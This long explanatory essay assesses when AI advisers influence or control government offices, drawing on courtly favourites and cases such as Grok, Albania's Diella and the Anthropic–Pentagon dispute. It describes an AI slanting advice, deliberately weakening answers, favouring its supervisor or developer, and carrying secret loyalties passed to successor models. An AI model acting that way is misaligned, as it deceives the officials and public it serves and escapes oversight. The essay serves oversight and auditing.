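One reader objected that personal advisers with shared values could coordinate much better than people do, so companies would not have all the advantage. Another thought the richest people would pull ahead even if everyone's advisers were equally intelligent, because some profitable strategies need a lot of money to start. A third proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs debate under fixed rules as a kind of enormous parliament.

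Much of this disagreement depends on how large an advantage the more capable adviser has when two of them bargain. If the advantage is small, a cheap adviser may be enough to protect a tenant against a large landlord. Kulveit admits that he has no theory of this, and a lack of money forced his group to cut back its experiments on bargaining between AI systems. His argument is plausible where the outcome depends on out-thinking an opponent, as in a complicated lawsuit. It is weaker where a clear rule settles the matter, as when a tenant has a valid receipt.

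An assessor can check an office for this imbalance by comparing how often challenges to its decisions succeed before and after it adopts an AI adviser. If successful challenges fall from 30 in 100 to 15, the decisions may have improved, or the office may have become better at defending bad ones. To find out which, the assessor could ask an independent panel to decide a sample of the failed challenges again, without seeing the arguments the AI drafted for the office. The decisions have probably improved if the panel agrees with the office, but if it often sides with the challengers, the adviser is helping the office defeat challenges that should succeed.

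## What does the developer's hold on the adviser change?

An office that replaces one AI adviser with another still gets a system that some developer trained and can alter. Few favourites had such an organisation behind them. The closest equivalent at court was the royal confessor, a priest who heard the ruler's confession and often advised on policy. Many confessors belonged to a religious order, which had trained them and could send them instructions that the ruler never saw.

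The religious orders also wrote rules for confessors. In 1602 Claudio Acquaviva, the general (head) of the Jesuits, pushed forward regulations for those who served princes. *Hernando de Mendoça, General Acquaviva and the Controversy over Confession* links his decision to a confrontation with a Spanish Jesuit.

### Nithard and the Jesuits

When Philip IV of Spain died in 1665, his widow, Mariana of Austria, became regent for their three-year-old son. Her confessor, the Austrian Jesuit Juan Everardo Nithard, had taught her as a child and come with her to Madrid. According to *Un jesuita en la cima de la Inquisición* (Sáenz Berceo, 2006), her father, the emperor, had picked him as her tutor from nine candidates the Jesuits put forward. Philip had left a committee of six to advise her, but she didn't trust its members. At first she asked Nithard about politics after her morning confession. Later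 she also saw him from three to five in the afternoon to prepare her answers for the committee's secretary, who came in next.

Mariana wanted Nithard on the committee, so she appointed him head of the Spanish Inquisition, a post that came with a seat. As a Jesuit, Nithard had vowed not to accept such honours unless the pope ordered him to, so she persuaded the pope to give the order. The papal ambassador supported her request, partly because he expected Nithard to be useful to Rome. Sáenz Berceo believes that Nithard did not want the post, but *El poder. De la privanza de Nithard a las vísperas del cambio*, a study based on letters in the Jesuit archive, treats his reluctance as an act.

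His enemies asked whose orders he would follow. An anonymous pamphlet, attributed to a friar from the rival Dominican order, listed 36 "doubts" about him, including whether he would pass state secrets to the Jesuit general, who might share them with hostile countries, and whether he would fill the Inquisition with Jesuits. Only one of the 17 theological assessors he appointed was a Jesuit. The pamphlet also quoted the Jesuits' supposed secret instructions, which historians consider a forgery.

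The worry about the general was better founded. Giovanni Paolo Oliva, who then led the Jesuits, had urged Nithard to refuse the Inquisition, but he went on to send him a stream of requests. He asked for posts in Flanders for clergy who would oppose the Jansenists, a Catholic movement the Jesuits disliked, and for favours for Genoa, his native city. In October 1668 he reminded Nithard of a code they had agreed. If a letter had no cross on it, Oliva had written it only to satisfy whoever had asked him, and Nithard need not take much trouble over it. Nobody else reading the letters could have told which requests Oliva meant seriously.

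The letters show an outside body using its man at court, but most of them concern jobs and pensions. They contain little evidence that Oliva decided Spain's policy towards France or Portugal. Some of the favours may also have helped Spain, since two cardinals who received incomes from Sicily promised to support the crown in return.

Nithard did not fall because he had lost the queen's trust, as *Valido defenestrado embajador despreciado* (2020) points out. Don Juan José, Philip's illegitimate son, wanted to govern in his place and marched on Madrid in February 1669. The troops who were supposed to stop him changed sides. On 23 February Don Juan José sent Mariana an ultimatum, and two days later she signed the order for Nithard's expulsion, according to the Real Academia de la Historia's *Juan Everardo Nithard*. *The nuncio Federico Borromeo and the fall of Father Nithard (1668–69)* examines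 the papal ambassador's mediation during the crisis.

The Jesuits suffered for their connection with him. A crowd in Zaragoza burned a straw Jesuit outside the order's house. A Jesuit in Madrid had warned Oliva in 1665 that everyone would mock the order if it fell from such a height. An AI developer has a similar reason to be careful, because it could lose customers everywhere after a scandal in one ministry.

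But a developer has a much stronger hold on its model than Oliva had on Nithard. Oliva could only write to Nithard, who could refuse a request or ignore it. A developer can change the model itself, and the new version may keep none of the old one's opinions.

### Six ways to steer an adviser

| Means | What the developer does | What the principal can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards some answers over others before release | Only the resulting behaviour |
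| Published rules | States how the model should behave and whom it should obey | The text, but not how well the model follows it |
| Hidden instructions | Adds text that the model reads before each question | Nothing, unless someone discloses the text |
| Updates | Replaces the model or its instructions | The change, if the developer announces it |
| Refusals | Trains the model, or adds a filter, to decline some requests | An open refusal, but not a deliberately weak answer |
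| Withdrawal | Ends access to the model | The loss of service, at once |

Either the developer or the organisation that deploys the model can write hidden instructions. A ministry that builds its own tool usually writes most of them, so its technical staff may know what instructions the adviser has even if the minister does not. If the ministry buys a finished product, the supplier may keep the instructions secret.

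Updates are easier to check than training, because the office can compare the adviser before and after. Suppose an office keeps 200 old files on public contracts and runs them through the adviser twice. It recommends the larger bidder in 90 files the first time and 94 the second, which gives an idea of how much its answers vary by chance. After an update, it recommends the larger bidder in 125. The update has almost certainly changed the advice, though officials would still have to read the files to decide whether the advice is worse. Nobody can make this comparison if the developer replaces the old version without notice and the office has no record of its answers.

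A change to a shared model also reaches every office that uses it. It can therefore do more harm than one bad letter from Oliva, but more people can notice it.

### Whom the published rules put first

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own fundamental rules first, and nobody else can override them. Any further instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those of the organisation that deploys the model, then those of the user. Default habits, such as tone, rank last, and the organisation or the user may change them.

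Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists the same parties in the same order: Anthropic, then the deploying organisation, then the user. But it describes this as a rough order of trust, not a strict ranking. Users have some protections that the deploying organisation can't remove. For example, Claude should tell users when it can't help with something, so that they can look elsewhere. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical.

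In a government office, the ministry is usually the deploying organisation and the minister is only a user. Both sets of rules therefore give more weight to whoever configures the system than to the minister. If a chief of staff instructs the adviser not to discuss problems with a pension plan, it may obey even when the minister asks about them. Under Anthropic's rules, it should at least say that there is something it won't discuss, and an alert minister would then know to ask a person instead.

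These documents state what the developers intend, but training can fall short of that. In So and Imas's experiment, models favoured their supervisor even though the researchers had told them to be objective, which suggests such a gap. A government may also receive a different product from the one the public uses. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so an office should ask which rules apply to the version it has bought.

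### Cases in which users heard something different

The clearest public examples involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that it had hidden instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on and to monitor its replies around the clock.

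Users then noticed in July that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that when someone asked the model what it thought, it had reasoned that it should look for what the company or Musk had said. On this account, nobody had ordered it to consult Musk. That makes the case more worrying for an office than the other two, because a search for unauthorised instructions would have found nothing.

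People caught all three quickly, but Grok answers in public, where a huge number of users can compare its replies. The change in May was also so clumsy that it showed up in conversations about other subjects. A minister's adviser has a small audience, and a slant that affected only advice on satellite contracts, say, might last much longer. The Grok cases show that a developer, or one of its employees, can change what a model tells people about politics, but they are a poor guide to how often anyone would notice such a change.

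Withdrawal is at least easy to notice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after customers had persuaded the company to bring it back. Some objected again, but this time the company went ahead. Losing a model matters less to an office than losing a minister mattered to a king, provided that somebody has tested a good replacement.

### Secret loyalties

A developer could go further and give a model a secret loyalty. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, because it would seem to work for the institution while covertly advancing another person's interests. When the loyalty is open, as when a president demands that government software put his orders first, people can at least argue about it.

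Forethought considers a senior executive at a leading AI company the most likely person to install a secret loyalty, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also do it. An adviser with a secret loyalty could give slightly worse help to everyone except the person it served, or mislead that person's opponents about strategy. A minister who relied on it would have a favourite in the old sense, an ambitious human being, but he would influence her through the software and she might never have met him.

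In April 2025, Forethought wrote about AI systems much more capable than those of the time. It thought that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing was then very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work by many people. It expected this obstacle to shrink as AI took over the work of building AI. An executive could then instruct software instead of engineers who might object, and one generation of secretly loyal systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. These loyalties could be very hard to detect, particularly for outside auditors whose AI was weaker than the company's.

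There seems to be no documented case of a secret loyalty in a government's AI adviser. A developer has a strong reason not to build one in, since discovery would probably destroy its business. The danger comes mainly from an insider who cares more about power than about the company, and trusting the company as a whole does little to rule out such a person.

### The US government and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI developer Anthropic quarrelled openly over who should set the limits on the military's use of AI. The department wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was already using, would not drop its restrictions against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced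 that the company could not in good conscience agree.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would also discourage military contractors from using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

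The department's officials said they had no plans for either forbidden use. They argued that the law and the elected government, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic, and a general does not want to learn during an operation that a company objects to it.

Anthropic replied that AI had made some kinds of surveillance possible before the law caught up, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. Forethought gives a broader reason for such limits. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and the chance that these people would refuse illegal or immoral ones has been an important check on power. A ruler who replaces them with obedient software loses that check, and a developer's rules could restore part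 of it.

Anthropic had considerable influence here but did not control the government. The department knew what the restrictions were, could dismiss the company and had another supplier within a day. The six months allowed for the change suggest that dismissal would still cause the military some difficulty. The government can argue against a restriction it can read, or go elsewhere, but a developer that hides a slant takes the decision away without telling anyone. The Jesuits' vow against accepting honours was an open restriction, and Mariana could ask the pope to lift it, but Oliva's crosses were hidden from her.

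The dispute also shows that this check is fragile, because it works only if the developer is willing to lose the contract and its competitors insist on similar terms. A ruler who wants to misuse an adviser could reward the most compliant company and punish the rest. The power to refuse a government's bad orders also lets a company refuse good ones, such as an order to help investigate the company itself.

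### State-run and openly released models

A government could train its own model to free itself from a private company's rules, but it would then need to decide who controls the training. If the president does, the adviser may work well for him but give ministers, judges and legislators advice that suits him. If a technical agency does, its head gains the hold that the company had. Forethought warns that putting all advanced AI development into a single government project would concentrate access to the technology, and in one of its scenarios the project's director takes over the country. A smaller state-run model alongside private ones would carry less of this risk, though it might give worse advice.

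Developers have less control over models they release openly. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. If an office runs its own copy, the developer can't withdraw it, update it without permission or read the office's questions. Keeping the questions private would answer the old fear that a confessor might pass state secrets to the head of his religious order.

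But the copy keeps the effects of its original training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and users soon found that it avoided questions about the killing of protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989. The next month the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer them. The office could do the same if it knew which answers to correct, but most offices would have to hire somebody to do it. Whoever retrains and runs the copy then has much of the hold that the original developer had, and a contractor with three employees may attract far less scrutiny than a famous AI company.

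An open model therefore helps an office more if its main worry is losing service or confidentiality than if it is worried about slanted advice. In either case, the assessor should ask who can change the copy the office uses.

### What to put in the contract

The contract should name the exact version of the model, require notice before any change, and let the office keep the old version long enough to run its own files through both. The notice period for withdrawal should depend on how the office managed in its trial fortnights without the system. If the office would need four months to hire and train replacements, a contract that lets the developer withdraw after 30 days gives the developer a good deal of power over the office, even if the developer never threatens to withdraw.

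The office should receive the full text of all hidden instructions, including any that the developer adds, and a dated record of who changed them. Some developers may resist, since these texts can help people get around safety measures. Letting a few cleared officials read them would be a reasonable compromise. If nobody outside the developer may see the instructions, the office can't tell whether the advice changed because of the facts or because of the developer.

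Similarly, the developer should list the uses it forbids, and the system should decline requests openly rather than substitute a weaker answer. The contract should specify who settles disputes over whether a use is forbidden, and what service continues in the meantime. It should also specify where the office's questions go, who can read them and whether the developer may train on them.

Finally, the assessor should ask which parts of the office's work affect the developer's interests. An adviser from an AI company may have to summarise a proposal to tax data centres or to make AI companies liable for harm. The assessor can ask it to summarise such a proposal and a matching one for another industry, then have outside specialists compare the summaries. A single pair proves little because the proposals will differ in other ways. But if the adviser consistently plays down the benefits of the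 proposals that would cost its developer money across twenty pairs, the office should use a different source on those subjects.

The developer is less likely to control the minister's office if the office can read the adviser's instructions, has rejected or delayed at least one update, and has a tested replacement. If the developer can change the adviser without notice and the office could not manage without it, that is strong evidence of control. The developer could then direct decisions that the minister believes are her own, whether or not it has ever wanted to.

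## Applying the tests to three kinds of deployment

An assessor who reports on a real office has to combine the tests, and the result depends heavily on how the leader uses AI. Most deployments fall somewhere among three cases: an elected leader who asks a public chatbot for second opinions, a government office whose AI system selects, summarises and drafts everything the leader signs, and an autocrat with one AI adviser and a frightened staff. Sweden provides a real example of the first, Albania is building something close to the second, and the third is hypothetical.

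The verdict can be influence, control or partial control. Partial control here means that the adviser meets the test for control on some subjects or stages of the work but not others.

| Test | Leader with a public chatbot | Office that runs on one AI system | Autocrat with a frightened staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Low, because officials still prepare decisions | High once staff stop preparing files | High if he trusts nobody else's work |
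| Isolation | Low, but could grow | Moderate: visitors get in, but papers pass through the system | Severe even before he uses AI |
| Control of information | Low | High | High |
| Ability to judge | Good on politics, weaker on technical claims | Weak wherever staff cannot explain the advice | Weak, because nobody dares to correct him |
| Aims and followers | None evident | A team whose jobs depend on the system | Technicians who run the system |
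| Many principals | Millions, including his opponents | Every ministry that shares the system | Perhaps only him |
| Copies | Easy to compare chatbots | A second system may share the same faults | He can question copies in secret |
| Developer | Can change the chatbot without notice | Depends on the contract | A foreign company or his own technicians |
| Missing evidence | Which decisions changed | Results of altered files and of work without the system | Almost everything |
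| Verdict | Influence | Partial control | Control, if he relies on it |

### Why the findings do not add up to a score

Adding up marks for each test would be misleading, because an adviser can control an office only if the office relies on it heavily and either checks it poorly or would find it hard to dismiss. Low reliance therefore rules out control, however badly the office does on the other tests. Good checking also rules it out, provided the office can act on what the checkers find.

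An office might do badly on six of the eight tests. Its leader sees few people and understands little of what he signs, and every other ministry uses the same system. But inspectors read the original files and tell him what the system got wrong, and his clerks could take the work back within a fortnight. The system has a great deal of influence over this office but doesn't control it. A second office might do badly on only three tests: the leader signs nearly everything, nobody reads the originals, and replacing the system would take a year. The system controls this second office, even though the office does badly on fewer tests.

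A little arithmetic shows why one strong safeguard can count for so much. Let r be the share of bad recommendations that the leader signs, and c the share of those that checkers catch in time. Out of 100 bad recommendations, the number that stand is:

100 × r × (1 − c)

If r is 0.9 and c is 0.1, 81 stand. Persuading the leader to be more sceptical, so that r falls to 0.8, reduces this only to 72. Appointing inspectors who catch 95% reduces it to between four and five, even if the leader remains just as trusting. The calculation assumes that the inspectors are equally good on every subject. If they never look at harbour contracts, they catch no slant there and c is zero for that subject, so the verdict may need to differ from one subject to another.

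### An elected leader who asks a chatbot

In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he regularly consulted AI chatbots, including ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, for a second opinion. PC Gamer reported that many people were unhappy about it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, warned that using the tools for simple things could lead to overconfidence in them. Kristersson's spokesman said that the prime minister did not put sensitive information into the chatbots.

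A Swedish prime minister would find it hard to give a chatbot control of the government even if he wanted to. The government takes its formal decisions collectively, at meetings that at least five ministers must attend, and officials prepare the papers beforehand. Kristersson could have stopped using both services at any time without delaying this work. The chatbots did not determine which papers reached him, and if he did not give them sensitive material, they often had less information about the decision than he did.

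A prime minister who asks a chatbot what other countries have done runs different risks. He may not be able to tell a true answer from an invented one, as the persuasion experiments suggest. He may also ask it a question he would once have put to a sceptical colleague. His opponents and the journalists who cover him can use the same service, so he and they may all miss the same objection.

He was sensible to compare ChatGPT with Le Chat, which comes from a different developer, but evidence on correlated error suggests their agreement should have reassured him only a little. Either developer could change its product without asking him. One critic correctly pointed out that he was relying on a company he did not control, but he could stop using its product far more easily than a ministry with a long contract could. The chatbots have shown no sign of ambitions of their own, and most of the people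 who would defend them are satisfied customers.

By these tests, the chatbot has influence over Kristersson, but probably not much. The public does not know how often he changed his mind after asking it something, or on what. An assessor would want a month of his questions, a note of what he intended to do before asking each one, and a list of the people he also consulted. The verdict would move towards partial control if the chatbot's answers regularly settled one kind of decision, such as the wording of a sanctions policy, and nobody else reviewed the result. That seems unlikely in a cabinet system, but it could happen with matters a leader decides alone, such as whom to promote.

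### An office where AI prepares everything

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a digital figure in traditional costume, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. The European Union's security research institute notes that Albania was the first country to appoint an AI system to its cabinet (EUISS, 2025). Diella was to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Corruption made procurement a sensible choice. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) reports that 30 former high officials have been prosecuted in corruption cases, with ten convicted.

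Diella's title is a poor guide to what the system does. Unlike favourites, who had power without the office, it has so far had little of the power that goes with its office. It began as a virtual assistant on the government's website for citizens, and most of its work has still been of that kind. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports more than three million interactions. *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, an article in the McGill International Review, says that procurement was never going to be Diella's job alone.

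The larger system had not yet been built in 2026. At a press conference that year, published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had no objection to them, and that building could begin. Diella would collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registries, help to write the specifications for each tender, calculate the maximum price, and review and evaluate the offers. On 17 November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). The new procurement system is due to enter the next year's budget, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

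If Albania builds all this, the system will select the facts, prepare the documents and propose the winner. That is close to the second case, except that it would cover one kind of decision and not everything a leader signs. The eight tests give mixed results:

- **Dependence** is likely to rise. Ministries no longer run their own tenders, because a central purchasing body does it for them. This removes an opportunity for corrupt ministers, but after a few years the ministries may have nobody left who could run a tender.
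- **Isolation** is a smaller problem than in most offices. A losing bidder has money at stake and a strong reason to complain, so the prime minister will hear from people whom the system has disappointed.
- **Control of information** would be high. Taking documents straight from registries would stop an official from tampering with them, which is a real gain. But a mistake in a registry would then enter every bid from that company, and the company would need some way to correct it.
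- **Ability to judge** matters most when someone writes the specification. If a tender for ambulances demands a ground clearance that only one manufacturer offers, the evaluation can be perfectly fair and still have only one possible winner. Somebody at the purchasing body needs to know enough about ambulances to object.
- **Aims and followers** were part of Rama's case for Diella. He said that "she has no personal interests", which is the argument that Chinese emperors made for eunuchs. It may well be true of the software, but it does not cover the people who write its rules.
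- **Many principals** would use it, since one system would serve the whole state. Albania also planned AI assistants for 83 members of parliament by the end of 2026, which would brief them on sessions they had missed and suggest responses in debate, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. If those ran on the same model as Diella, members might overlook the faults in a tender that Diella had overlooked.
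- **Copies** raise a similar question about Gjoni. Rama expects the two systems together to have much greater control over the process. If both use the same model, the second will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.
- **The developer** is the most troubling part. The state agency that built Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, as 24 Orë's *OCCRP* reports, and Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that Diella was a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation is not a conviction, and neither report shows that anyone slanted the software. Rama has announced a new state-owned technology company, but a change of company would not by itself tell a bidder who can alter the rules.

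Rama has promised that anyone with a complaint will be able to trace the process back to the start and check it by hand. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that it will not be closed off on Diella's screen. A losing bidder who can read every page has the motive to find a mistake and the knowledge to recognise one. This would be better protection than most leaders' offices have, because nobody loses a contract when a briefing leaves something out. But it depends on having people who can still do the work by hand and a body with the power to reverse a result. It also helps less if the specification discouraged honest companies from bidding at all.

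Parliament has been a weaker check so far. When Rama presented his programme in September 2025, opposition members banged on their tables and the session ended after 25 minutes. The programme passed with 82 votes out of 140, according to Fortune (2025). The opposition claimed that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how.

For an office that fully matches the second case, the best starting verdict is partial control. The leader will still overrule the system on subjects she knows or cares about, and staff will catch some mistakes elsewhere. On routine technical files, she will probably sign what the system drafts, and nobody will have read the material it left out. The verdict should rise to control if altered files get through unnoticed on most subjects and the office cannot manage a fortnight without the system. It should drop to influence if officials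 can explain the advice and the leader has a second source for what the system omits. Albania's procurement system has no such record yet, so the present Diella does not qualify even for a verdict of partial control over tenders.

### An autocrat with one adviser

The third case combines Harari's autocrat with the court of Zhao Gao. The ruler can overrule everyone, his officials are afraid to bring him bad news, and he turns to an AI system because it seems the only adviser with nothing to gain.

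If he relies on it heavily, this deployment is the most likely of the three to be a case of control. His officials will not tell him that the system is wrong, because contradicting it could look like contradicting him. He cannot check its reports against theirs, since they may have adjusted theirs to match. His ability to switch the system off at any moment is a limited safeguard, because he would first need a reason to suspect it and would then have only his frightened officials to ask.

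Three things could make the verdict milder. An autocrat who is suspicious of everyone may be suspicious of software too. If he consults it only occasionally, it has only influence. He could also test it without any help by asking fresh copies about one of his plans under a false name.

The system may instead have learned to agree with him. His decisions would then follow his own opinions, supported by better arguments, and it would be wrong to say that the system controlled him. He might still lead the country into a disaster, and it would matter little to his subjects whether the system had controlled him.

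Somebody also has to maintain the system. If a foreign company does, it can alter or withdraw the product. If the ruler's own technicians do, they are as frightened of him as everybody else and have good reason to remove any answer that might anger him. One of them could also slant the answers himself. That technician would be the nearest thing to a favourite in the old sense, a person with ambitions and constant access to what the ruler reads.

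Almost no direct evidence exists about such a ruler. An outside assessor could not run trials in his office, and officials who reported a bad result might be punished. The verdict of control rests on the mechanism and what happened at earlier courts, so it deserves less confidence than the verdict on Kristersson.

### Mistaking frequent use for control

The reaction to Kristersson shows how easily people treat use as a sign of control. An assessor can learn little from how often a minister uses a chatbot without knowing what the questions were about. One minister might ask 1,000 questions in a year, 990 of them requests to translate or shorten a text, and change no decision as a result. Another might ask only 12, each about whom to appoint as a judge, and follow the answer every time without telling anybody. A newspaper with both sets of records would probably write about the first minister,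 although the second is in much more danger.

An assessor can avoid this mistake by starting with the 20 most important decisions of the past year. For each one, she can find out where the recommendation came from and who could have stopped the decision. If the system contributed to 18 of them but people could have stopped all 18, the office relies heavily on AI but is still in charge. If it contributed to only three, all on water supply, and nobody could have stopped those, the system may have partial control of water policy.

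### Mistaking a signature for judgement

Governments often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person signs the decision. DW reports, for instance, that Rama is directly responsible for Diella. Albanians therefore know whom to blame if a tender goes wrong, which is valuable, but this doesn't show them whether he or anyone else considered the tender before it was approved.

Niu borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the official who signs takes the blame for an organisation whose software did most of the work. Even if she suspects an error, she may find it safer to sign than to use her own judgement. If she overrules the system and is wrong, the mistake is hers and she has ignored an expensive tool, whereas if she follows it and it is wrong, she can say that it is usually reliable.

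Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, rewards companies that use AI to reject requests for treatment Medicare considers wasteful, according to Schneier on Security. The trial began in six states in January 2026, and a human clinician has to review each refusal. To judge whether this review is a serious check, an assessor would need to know details such as how much time the clinician has. A clinician who reviews 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which may be enough for an obvious case but not for a patient with a long history. If the same clinician reviews 24, they have 20 minutes for each, which makes the review a much stronger check.

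As with the override rate, how often reviewers change the result means little until the assessor has slipped in some files with known errors.

### Safeguards for each condition

Rulers who worried about their ministers created safeguards, some of which closely resemble those Niu and Forethought propose for AI. Each safeguard mainly addresses one condition, so an office should choose one for the condition where it is weakest.

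**Control of information.** From the late seventeenth century, the Kangxi emperor of Qing China let chosen officials write to him in secret, bypassing the Grand Secretariat. His successor, the Yongzheng emperor, extended the privilege to more than a thousand people. They sent their reports in locked boxes, and he wrote his answers on them himself. No writer knew who else was reporting on the same matter, so lying was risky.

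The system brought in so many memorials that a new body, the Grand Council, grew up to help the emperor deal with them, and it became the next gatekeeper. Later in the eighteenth century, officials were sending copies of their memorials to the Council, whose members included Heshen, the Qianlong emperor's favourite. When Heshen fell from power in 1799, the new emperor had to forbid the copies. A leader's direct line could acquire a gatekeeper in the same way today. If 200 messages a day arrive on it, someone will suggest that the AI system summarise them.

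Niu's counterpart is the list of omissions described earlier. It would come with each important answer, in a bundle that separates the documents the model read, the documents the software found but excluded, and the passages it cut for length. Every exclusion would carry a standard code, such as "duplicate", "too old" or "wrong jurisdiction", so a reviewer could notice if most of the documents marked "too old" were safety warnings. This can work without access to the model's internals. It fails if nobody reads the bundles, or if the system assigns the codes and nobody checks them. It also cannot show documents that the search never found, so the locked boxes are still useful.

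**A ruler unable to judge.** Under the early Tang dynasty, the Secretariat drafted the emperor's edicts and the Chancellery reviewed them and could send them back. In the early ninth century, a reviewer named Li Fan used to write his objections on the edict itself. When a clerk suggested attaching a separate sheet, Li Fan replied that this would be a memorandum, not a rejection. He understood that the office had power because it could stop an edict from going forward.

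How well the right worked depended on the people who used it. In 629 Emperor Taizong complained that his officials had stopped objecting, and said that anybody could do the job if it consisted of signing edicts and passing on papers. About eighty years later, princesses were selling government posts through edicts that bypassed the review. By 723 the heads of the two bodies were working as a single office, which blurred the line between drafting and reviewing.

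Niu would similarly make approval harder when the stakes are high. The software would impose a delay and accept a signature only after the official had asked for further evidence, looked at the sources or written a reason. Private companies have little incentive to slow their customers down, so Niu expects such pauses to come mainly from public purchasing rules and regulation. Officials may learn to click through the pauses or have the same AI write their reasons. An assessor can check for this by reading 50 of the reasons. If most would fit any file, the pause has become a formality. A pause also does little for an official who lacks the expertise to use it.

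**Isolation.** Councils and rival ministers gave a ruler more than one person to listen to. After 1661 Louis XIV's finance minister, Colbert, competed with the Le Tellier family, who ran the army, and each side had a reason to tell the king about the other's failures. Such arrangements can be weakened from within, as when Olivares moved business from the councils to juntas filled with his own men. Rivals may also exaggerate each other's faults or agree to share the gains.

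For an AI system, Niu proposes that every important recommendation should come with a critique, and that somebody should record whether the recommendation or the critique prevailed and why. Officials then need no special courage to disagree, because the procedure requires it. But a critique from a copy of the same model is likely to miss what the model missed, and a critique that always loses soon becomes a formality. The record helps people notice this, since 200 losses in a row would mean that either the recommendations are excellent or nobody takes the critiques seriously. Li Fan's point applies here too, because a critique does little if the leader can skip it.

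**Dependence.** Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The two ways to do this protect against different risks. If the finance ministry uses one company's model and the defence ministry another's, a slant in either model affects only one ministry, but each ministry still depends on a single supplier. If both models work on the same files, officials can compare the results and carry on with one model when the other fails, at roughly twice the cost. A small office could give the second model one file in ten, which would at least keep it ready for use.

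Using several suppliers protects an office less if their models make the same mistakes, or if one contractor connects them all to the same database and writes the instructions. The office also still depends on AI in general. To reduce that dependence, some people have to keep doing the work themselves, as with the cap and the reset in Oberman's model.

**The developer's hold.** A developer that also decides whether its system is good enough can end up optimising for whatever it measures. Niu cites an American health algorithm that used the cost of past care to measure how ill people were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm gave them lower priority. This stayed largely hidden until outside researchers examined the algorithm. Niu therefore wants a separate team to have the power to block a release, and to show that it has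 used that power. Forethought would add audits that check the model, its training data and its code for secret loyalties. A team that has never blocked a release may not be independent in practice, and the audits could miss a well-hidden loyalty.

Nearly all these safeguards need a leader who wants them or cannot remove them. In Sweden the rule about five ministers applies whether or not the prime minister likes it, but an autocrat can dismiss the reviewers and cancel the second contract. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, though it thinks some would be hard for one person to undo, such as terms of use enforced by the software. An autocrat might also keep a few for his own sake. The Yongzheng emperor opened his locked boxes to learn what his ministers were hiding from him, not to protect the public. A ruler who suspects his AI adviser has the same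 reason to keep a channel that the AI cannot read.
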